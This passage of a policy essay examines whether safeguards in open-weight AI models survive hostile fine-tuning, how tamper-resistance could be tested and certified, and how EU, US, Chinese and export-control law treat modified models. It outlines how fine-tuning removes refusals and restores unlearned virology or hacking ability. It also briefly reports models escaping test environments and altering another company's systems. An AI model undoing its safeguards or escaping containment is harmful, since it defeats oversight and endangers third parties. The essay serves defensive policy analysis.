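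Rosati and colleagues also didn't test the unfiltered model in an arrangement that made it learn faster. It might again have learned faster than the filtered one, in which case filtering would still give some advantage when both models face the best available attack. They used the simplest form of training and note that other forms need their own analysis. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that different attacks would probably extract more than their own did.

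Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering training data can slow an attack in practice. But a developer can't prove that this protection is durable by showing that the dangerous documents were absent from the data, and a regulator can't rely on one fixed fine-tuning test. A developer could pass such a test by rearranging the weights of an unfiltered model, much as a manufacturer could design a pill to resist one particular grinder.

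### Tests that try to break the safeguard

In a tampering evaluation, testers modify the model as an attacker might and then measure the dangerous capability. They usually fine-tune the model, but they can also merge it with another model, delete some of its weights, store its weights at lower precision or interfere with its internal activity while it runs. A safeguard that withstands one of these modifications may fail against another.

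The result of a fine-tuning test also depends on the testers' settings, and poor settings can make a weak safeguard look strong. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, because studies differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It provides common tools and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. Shared tests make comparisons fairer, but developers can tune their safeguards to them, so regulators would still need testers who invent new attacks.

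OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of gpt-oss went further than most. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, both by removing its refusals and by training it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This covers both restoring old knowledge and teaching new skills, as a determined attacker would.

They also compared the result with other open-weight models and found that it added only marginally to what people could already do in biology. This comparison addressed how much difference the model's release would make, while the one with o3, the stronger hosted model, addressed how dangerous the model could become, so a model could fail one and pass the other.

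OpenAI had the staff, tools and computing power to mount a serious attack on its own model, and few outside testers could match those resources. But it also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its testers used 2025 methods, while attackers can apply newer ones to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

Few developers test how hard their safeguards are to undo. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of shared tests encourages superficial safeguards, because a measure that only hides a capability can do well when nobody tries to undo it.

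### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 shows what developers now report instead. The company said it removed material about cyberattacks to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still far above the 33.3% that *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports for the previous model, Kimi K3.

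The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

One reason may be that Moonshot removed the data late in training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its training after pretraining. Removing data at that stage can keep a model from learning new skills, but it can't remove what the base model has already learned. A model that is very good at programming will also probably remain fairly good at finding flaws in code.

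Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with an uncut version, which few developers do. The comparison isolates the effect of the cuts on the model as released, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points, which is the number a regulator would need. Users may also have little reason to restore them, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

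Outside testers can work within a release schedule. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, wrote a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability while the weights were still unreleased. Eleven days is enough for standard tests but very little time for a serious attempt to break a safeguard.

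### What a certificate would have to state

A certificate of tamper resistance would be a claim that a particular kind of attacker, with particular resources, can't restore a capability above a stated level. It would need at least five items. The table has a hypothetical example for a model whose developer filtered virology out of the training data.

| Item | What the certificate has to specify | Example |
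|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, equipment and knowledge of existing methods | Five engineers experienced in fine-tuning who know all published attacks |
| Budget | Money, computing and time, including failed attempts | $20,000 and six weeks |
| Data | What the attacker can use for training and put in the prompt | All public papers, plus a collection chosen by two virologists |
| Success threshold | The test, the score that counts as restoration, and how well the model must still work | Half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, with general ability nearly intact |
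| Expiry date | When the claim lapses, and what would end it sooner | Twelve months, or when someone publishes a cheaper attack |

The description of the attacker should cover methods as well as people. Given the findings of Rosati and colleagues, specifying a number of fine-tuning steps isn't enough. The testers must be free to change the model in any way the budget allows before they start counting steps. They should also report which training method they used, which weights they changed and how long they searched for good settings, so that others can judge how hard they tried.

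The budget should be in money and working time as well as tokens. The attack on Glarou and Jaggi's largest model took half a minute, but it would look much more demanding if a certificate listed only the 20-fold increase in tokens needed for restoration.

The certificate has to distinguish the data the attacker trains on from the data the attacker puts in the prompt. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues would look strong if testers had no documents, but weak if testers could supply the right abstract with each question.

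Li, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's score on the dangerous capability rises above one threshold and its general performance stays above another. The second condition excludes attacks that wreck the model, which is sensible for a chatbot. But someone who wants a tool for a single task may not care whether it can still write an essay, so a regulator should require a successful attack to preserve only the general abilities that the misuse needs.

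A threshold based on an unfiltered model also requires such a model to exist. O'Brien and colleagues trained both versions, but a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run will rarely train an unfiltered version as well. It could compare pairs of small models instead, but the advantage of suppression over filtering grew from 3 to 20 times between the smallest and largest models that Glarou and Jaggi tested, so small models may be a poor guide to large ones. A threshold set at a fixed score needs no unfiltered model, but experts would have to agree on which score marks a dangerous level of ability.

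### How much could a test prove?

One successful attack proves that a removed capability is easy to restore, because anyone can repeat it, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that restoring it is hard.

Suppose a regulator hires 20 independent teams that are typical of the attackers it worries about, and all of them fail. If each such team had a 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about one time in 20. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident only that the true chance is below about 14%. That may not be reassuring, because attackers can share their results. Even if each team had only a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 teams would succeed is

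1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A mathematical proof would not depend on how hard the testers tried, but it would have to show a limit on how fast a model can learn under every attack the certificate covers, including attacks that first rearrange the weights. Rosati and colleagues identify this as the missing requirement. They suggest that measures of how strongly the weights respond to training might help with such a proof, but measuring this at release isn't enough, because the response changes during training. For now, a certificate can only state that named testers with a stated budget failed to restore the capability by a certain date.

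That is still useful to a regulator choosing between two releases, provided that the certificate expires, because attack methods improve, computing gets cheaper, and someone may publish a dataset that the original testers lacked. When the certificate expires, the regulator can't recall the model, but it can order a new test, warn hosting platforms and refuse to accept the same safeguard as sufficient for the developer's next release.

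## What do AI laws and bills say about models that users can modify?

No major AI law in force requires a developer to certify how much it would cost to restore a capability it removed. Most of these laws apply to open-weight models, or at least to the largest ones, but they mostly cover the model as the developer publishes it. Someone who cheaply restores a dangerous capability rarely takes on any of the developer's duties.

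### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop models capable of a wide range of tasks and put them on the EU market. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 lifts the first two duties for models whose weights are published under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly in its July 2025 guidelines. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify.

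The exemption does not extend to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models, including those who publish the weights, must test them (partly by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

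A capable open-weight model can still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took

6 × 37,000,000,000 × 14,800,000,000,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its provider has no duty under the Act to test it for dangerous capabilities.

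The closest thing to an official tamper-resistance requirement is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to safeguards that are robust enough under attack, including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they plan to release the model. Developers who publish weights therefore have to plan for fine-tuning by strangers, while those who host a model and offer no fine-tuning service mostly don't. Each company decides what counts as robust enough and defends that choice to the Commission's AI Office, because the code doesn't set a budget, a dataset or a score.

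Supporters of this flexibility can point out that attack methods change faster than regulations. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can show this in another way.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one under the AI Act, with duties limited to the modification. The Commission didn't want this to happen to every small business that adapts a model, so its guidelines apply the rule only to changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, they use computing. A modifier becomes a provider if

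computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

The rule is easier to picture in tokens. In the usual estimate of training computation, 6 × N × D, fine-tuning leaves N, the number of weights, unchanged. If the developer pretrained the model on D tokens and a modifier trains all the weights on d tokens, the share is therefore

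(6 × N × d) ÷ (6 × N × D) = d ÷ D

To become a provider, a modifier has to train the model on a third as many tokens as its developer did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to attack models pretrained on 550 billion, or 0.055%, and would have needed about 600 times as many to reach one third. Their models were too small to count as general-purpose under the guidelines, but the percentage would be even lower for larger models, because developers pretrain those on many more tokens. For example, someone who fine-tunes on 1 million tokens a model pretrained on 2 trillion would need 667,000 times as many to reach one third.

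The rule can also apply to the wrong people. A company that trains a model on a very large collection of Icelandic text could become a provider even if the model is no more dangerous as a result, while someone who restores the model's knowledge of virology in an afternoon would not become one.

When it published the guidelines, the Commission accepted that few modifiers would meet the threshold. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide who should write documentation. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because it is based on how much work the modifier did, and dangerous modifications often take very little. The DEA set its limits for chemical mixtures by looking at what illicit laboratories could use. An equivalent rule for models would be based on what the modified model can do.

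### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, by contrast put responsibility for cheap modifications on the original developer. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new one only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care to keep it from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

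The bill also required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of modification after training, and it barred them from releasing a model if the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An $80 restoration, like the one Maiwald and colleagues carried out on protein models, costs 1/125,000 of the threshold at which responsibility would have passed to the modifier. A developer of a covered model who relied on unlearning would have had to consider how easily ten harmless examples could undo it.

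Supporters regarded this as ordinary care. They argued that a company spending $100 million on a model can afford tests and is the only party able to withhold the model. Opponents replied that a developer can't supervise strangers who download its weights, so the safest legal choice would be never to publish them. Wiener narrowed the bill in response. The revised bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and it made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for those modifications.

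Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The veto changed the next round of state bills, which focused on transparency and dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### The state laws that followed

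California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main product of that change. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report before they deploy a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers open-weight releases. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require the developer to assess the model after hostile fine-tuning. A company could comply by testing only the model as published, provided its framework describes that approach honestly.

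Someone who fine-tunes a covered model has no duties under SB 53 unless their own training reaches the threshold. SB 53 also has no counterpart to SB 1047's concept of a "derivative", so it doesn't expressly make the original developer responsible for modified versions.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some risky releases, the Carnegie Endowment reported at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

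Both laws limit catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF. That limit suits a hosted model that causes one large disaster, but it works less well for an open-weight model whose safety measures have been undone and that hundreds of people use for separate attacks. The total damage could be very large without any one attack killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or costing $1 billion.

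Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could help with reversible safeguards if the auditors examine how a developer tested them. But auditors who only check whether a developer kept its own promises will not ask for a fine-tuning attack unless the developer promised to run one.

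### The federal review and open weights

The US government has relied on a voluntary programme so far. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for officials to review frontier models before release. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration created a licensing system anyway, citing steps such as the export order against Anthropic ten days after the signing. MacCarthy likewise calls the programme voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls.

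The reported exclusion of open-weight models followed an industry campaign. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, and Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. Google and OpenAI signed it some days after it came out, but Anthropic did not, according to Techdirt. The companies mainly argued that restrictions would harm the many American businesses that build on open models. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign achieved too much, because reviewing models would not mean banning them.

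During a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason to review the first model but exempt the second just because Meta made a separate business decision to release its weights. The exemption is even harder to defend if users can remove the model's safeguards, because the government has only one chance to examine the model before other people have copies.

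One can reasonably object to extending the current programme as it stands, because officials run it largely in secret and a small developer of open models might not be able to negotiate with them as a large company can. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026), a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law, so that companies would know the rules. Such a framework would address the objection about secrecy better than exempting open models would.

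### What the FRONTIER Act's text covers

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
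|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the developer or model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over releases | The government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

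The FRONTIER Act has the longest public history. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version with Trahan, a Democrat, on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), addresses open weights more directly than the state laws.

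The bill uses SB 53's broad definition of deployment and adds a rule for developers who first host a model and later release its weights. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must publish a report with the results before or at the time of the release. A developer who hosted a covered model first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, could not simply reuse the assessment it wrote for the hosted version.

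The text doesn't explicitly require this assessment to include fine-tuning attacks, but its definition of catastrophic risk suggests that it should. The definition covers any foreseeable and material risk that deploying a model will materially contribute to one of the listed disasters. If a model has only gone through unlearning, it is plainly foreseeable that users will restore the removed capabilities. A regulator could therefore require fine-tuning attacks when it writes the detailed rules, although a developer might argue in court that Congress would have mentioned them if it had wanted to require them.

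The bill counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that an older open-weight model already gives the same help. But a separate exclusion covers only information available from a source other than a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt). This suggests that the drafters did not want developers to justify a risky release by pointing to an earlier one.

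The bill would not cover most people who modify models. It defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. The natural reading is that the entity must have used that many operations itself. Otherwise, every hobbyist who fine-tuned a large open model would have to publish a risk report, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

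The bill requires developers to report within 72 hours any "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights, but an open licence normally authorises modification. So a developer who learned that a popular modified version of its model had regained a dangerous capability would probably have to report it only after a disaster, loss of control or some other listed event.

The regulator could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing, more of those models would fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

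Supporters like the bill's reliance on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that rules fixed in law won't keep up with the technology, but competing verifiers accountable to the government could. The industry group NetChoice objected to an earlier draft because audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That concern is weaker for published weights, which competitors can already inspect, but a developer may still want to protect its training data and methods.

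### Licences and government testers

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. A licence is the most natural fit for open weights of the three approaches, because it always applies before publication. The licensing body could demand evidence of how much it would cost to undo a model's safety measures, and refuse a release if the evidence was poor. Opponents can reply that officials will find it safer to refuse than to approve, and that delays would hurt small open-weight developers more than large companies that can sell hosted products in the meantime.

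The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, the Republican sponsor Maloy argues that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs argues that no other industry polices itself. The statement does not mention open-weight models.

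Evaluators inside a company could test unusually well whether users can undo a model's safeguards. They could see what the developer removed from the training data, compare the release version with an earlier one that still had the capability, and fine-tune the model before its release. Whether they ran these tests would depend on the government's safety standards. This arrangement would be much harder to apply to a foreign developer, which has no reason to admit American officials and can publish its weights from its own country.

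Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but they object to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. So capabilities that only closed models have when the bill passes could appear in open-weight models before its main testing rules apply.

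In September, Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined dozens of other groups in asking the Senate for binding standards and independent audits that would leave stricter state laws in place. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now for the government to prevent a dangerous release.

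### Would SAFE make developers liable for other people's changes?

Critics of the SAFE draft object that it would make developers liable for versions that someone else fine-tunes later. Hashim and colleagues describe the liability rule as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and this description only partly supports the critics.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to manage servers, and the resulting agent breaks into another firm's network on its own. Nobody intended the break-in, so the original developer could be liable if the fine-tuned version still counts as that developer's model under the final bill. Someone who restores a model's knowledge of virology and uses it to plan an attack does intend harm, so that case seems to fall outside a rule about unintended actions. The critics' worry is therefore more plausible for accidents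 involving agents than for deliberate restoration of dangerous knowledge.

Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Under ordinary American negligence law, courts often decline to hold a company liable for a stranger's deliberate crime, but they may hold it liable if the crime was foreseeable. Published research on undoing safeguards makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have expected a safeguard to fail.

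The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. The revised Product Liability Directive will partly address these problems. It expressly includes software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

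Under that directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial only if it creates or increases a risk and the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee the change. A developer who tests a safeguard thoroughly and records that users can undo it for $100 has foreseen the change, and so may find it harder to pass responsibility to the person who makes it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would exempt many hobbyists who share models with the safeguards undone.

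The case for making the developer pay is that only the developer can decide not to publish the model, and that injured people may never find an anonymous modifier or recover anything from one. The case against is that a developer who earns nothing from a downloaded copy and can't see how it is used would carry an open-ended risk that few insurers would cover. Dividing responsibility by restoration cost would partly address both concerns. Developers would be responsible for cheap, predictable changes, and modifiers for those that take serious effort. SB 1047 had roughly that structure, but its $10 million threshold would have left developers responsible for nearly all modifications.

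### Chinese rules and Chinese models

China produces many of the leading open-weight models, but its main AI rules regulate services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model but do not offer it to that public. Publishing weights therefore does not by itself bring a developer under these measures.

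In China, a company that runs a downloaded model as a public chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies that build on another developer's model must choose one already registered with the authorities. Unlike the EU and California, China places duties on those who modify a model however little they spent on the modification, but only if they offer a public service. The rules don't cover people who modify a model and use it privately, or users abroad.

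Chinese industry has published stricter advice. Under the framework that Z.AI helped write, developers would test a model after hostile fine-tuning. The framework is voluntary, and Moonshot's published comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro did not include such tests.

American lawmakers have focused on where the models come from. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. They called this a security risk that would take years to reverse, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

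That recommendation, like any safety law, needs a definition of a derivative model. Many American companies fine-tune Chinese models on their own data before using them. A restriction that ended once an American company had modified the weights could be avoided with a few minutes of training, while one that covered every model derived from the original would require contractors to trace the origins of each model they use.

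## Can a published file be controlled as a chemical is?

Anyone can rename, alter and copy a model file, so a contractor may struggle to trace where a model came from. In 1995 the DEA created a shortage of methamphetamine precursors. Governments can't do the same with a published model, though they can make it harder for companies and casual users to get. The best time to act is before release, but that is also when American free-speech law may constrain the government most.

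### How a file differs from a chemical

A trafficker who sells a kilogram of ephedrine no longer has it, and the buyer uses it up making the drug. The market needs constant new production, so closing two suppliers was enough to disrupt it. Someone who shares a model's weights still has them, and running the model doesn't use them up, so the supply would not fall even if the developer went out of business the day after release.

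Customs officers can open a container and test what is inside. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries a gigabit per second, sending it takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. If the sender encrypts the file, an inspector who intercepts it can't tell that it is a model.

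The difference that matters most for restoration is that one restored copy can serve everyone. A methamphetamine producer needs more precursor for every batch, so a rule that makes the precursor dearer raises the cost of every batch. Restoring a model is a one-off expense:

cost per user = restoration cost ÷ number of users + cost of downloading and running the model

If restoration costs $100,000 and 10,000 people use the result, the cost is $10 per user. If whoever did the work posts the model for free, the other users pay nothing.

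A higher restoration cost therefore does little to deter users one at a time. It helps by shrinking the group of people who could do the work, and with it the chance that one of them will publish the result. Suppose each capable person independently has a 0.1% chance of restoring a model and posting it. With 10,000 such people, someone almost certainly will. If a better safeguard leaves only 100, the chance is

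1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a tenfold increase in cost may achieve a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the starting cost. An increase from $80 to $800 excludes hardly anyone, while one from $20,000 to $200,000 could exclude most hobbyists and small teams. The organisations that can still afford it may prefer not to share a restored model.

### Where can a government still act?

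Before release, one company holds the weights, and a government can order it to wait. Release permanently ends the developer's control, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiers of release, where how open a release is depends on a rigorous risk assessment. For example, a developer might give the weights to vetted researchers some months before releasing them to the public.

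Once a model is public, regulators can turn next to the large hosting platforms, since they can remove files and most users start there. The legal website Lawfare describes talk in Washington of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that sanctions are "on the table". A liability rule based on a model's country of origin would remove many harmless models and leave dangerous American ones in place.

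Some cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist firm Together AI, run open-weight models themselves and sell access to them. These companies know exactly which models they offer and could drop one within a day. They also rent out bare machines, and a customer can load any model onto one without telling the provider.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Like the customer checks proposed in 2024, the rule targets the training of advanced models, so it would not cover restoration.

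Commercial users are the easiest to regulate, but they are also the least likely to want a weapon. Companies have auditors, insurers and contracts that require them to obey the law, so most would quickly stop using a banned model.

### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

MacCarthy argues that safety reviews can't be enforced unless the government can ban a model that fails. The journalist Tony Peng makes the standard objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy likens this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that many countries have banned guns and become safer. People who wanted a banned model would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a server from a company such as Google, both of which are subject to American law.

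This argument overstates how much people depend on those companies, since foreign websites and file-sharing networks also carry weights and many smaller models run on a personal computer. It is stronger for the largest models. Guns are also a poor comparison because they are physical goods. MacCarthy's other examples, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, are closer. Laws against sharing such files have made them riskier to host and harder for casual users to find, but copies still circulate.

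Whether an imperfect ban is good enough depends on the harm. The damage from fraud or routine hacking grows with the number of people doing it, so a ban that halves the number is worth having. With a biological weapon, one competent group with a single copy of the model could cause a catastrophe.

Peng's objection also assumes that only criminals do harm. MacCarthy cites a report by cybersecurity researchers that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. A law-abiding company could have a worse accident with such a model, and a ban would prevent that accident even if only law-abiding companies obeyed it.

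MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign data centres, developers and customers, and wants the United States to cooperate with China on narrow technical risks. To gain leverage, the United States would make compliance with its safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market. That would put some pressure on developers that sell hosted access alongside their open weights, but little on those that give their models away and earn nothing in the United States.

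### Export controls and published information

Export controls, the federal rules on what may cross the border, cover services, technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). An export can take place inside the country. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Export regulations largely exempt published software. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exception covers software that has been widely disseminated and reflects the constitutional protection of free access to information. Drug law has no similar exception, so a precursor chemical stays controlled however many people have it.

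The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied this principle to weights. It controlled the weights of advanced models but not published ones, according to the National Law Review. It also left out any unpublished model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one, so each larger open release would have raised the threshold. The rule covered a derivative of an open-weight model only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open-weight model. Restoring a capability takes far less training than that. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so in November 2026.

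The June 2026 order against Anthropic instead took the form of a letter to one company. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the order was lawful, because a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. Someone who downloads weights does, so the legal definition of an export fits open weights better than hosted access, but the exception for published software exempts them. The government could try to send such a letter before a developer publishes the weights, though the developer would probably challenge it in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has already sued over the June order.

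Sanctions have a similar gap. The emergency-powers law behind most of them bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a plaintiff has argued that Anthropic's Fable 5 qualifies. Anyone who wanted to keep hosting a sanctioned Chinese model could make the same argument about its published weights.

The exception doesn't yet cover unpublished weights, so they are plausibly one of the chokepoints where Khawam thinks export controls can still work. Advanced chips are another, since they are physical goods that few companies can make. Chip controls may delay the next foreign model but don't affect models already online.

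Applying export controls to open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. Export controls wouldn't cover an American who undoes a model's safety measures and uses it within the United States, because nothing has been exported.

### Are weights speech?

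The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require people to get permission before they publish. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers model weights, and the closest precedents are about encryption.

In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, required a licence to export it, and counted posting it online as export. Philip Karn, an engineer, could export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and a federal judge upheld the distinction in 1996. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to post an encryption program. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too few procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew that opinion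 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit also held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but said that courts should weigh what the code does as well as what it expresses.

People can't read a trillion weights the way they can read source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) uses this difference to argue that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Other contributors to Lawfare add that a law against sharing hazardous weights would target what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for instance, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

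By contrast, another Lawfare article argues that language models are made from human expression and produce more of it, so they have a claim to be treated as "pure speech". The government would then have to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Rozenshtein's distinction seems stronger for the file itself. But regulators measure a language model's dangerous capability by reading its answers, and a rule based on those answers looks more like one about content. A ban on a model that can help design a pathogen would be much easier to defend than a ban on one that repeats Chinese government opinions.

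*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials must decide quickly, go to court promptly if they want to stop publication, and bear the burden of proof there.

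Under chemical law, by contrast, a manufacturer who wants an exemption for a mixture has to show that it qualifies. A licence for model weights could combine the two approaches by requiring the developer to submit test results and the government to justify a refusal. A deadline for the government's decision would be harder to set, because testers may need weeks to attack a safeguard properly. If the law allowed only a few days, officials would have to approve models they had barely examined or refuse them without good evidence.

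### What open release is good for

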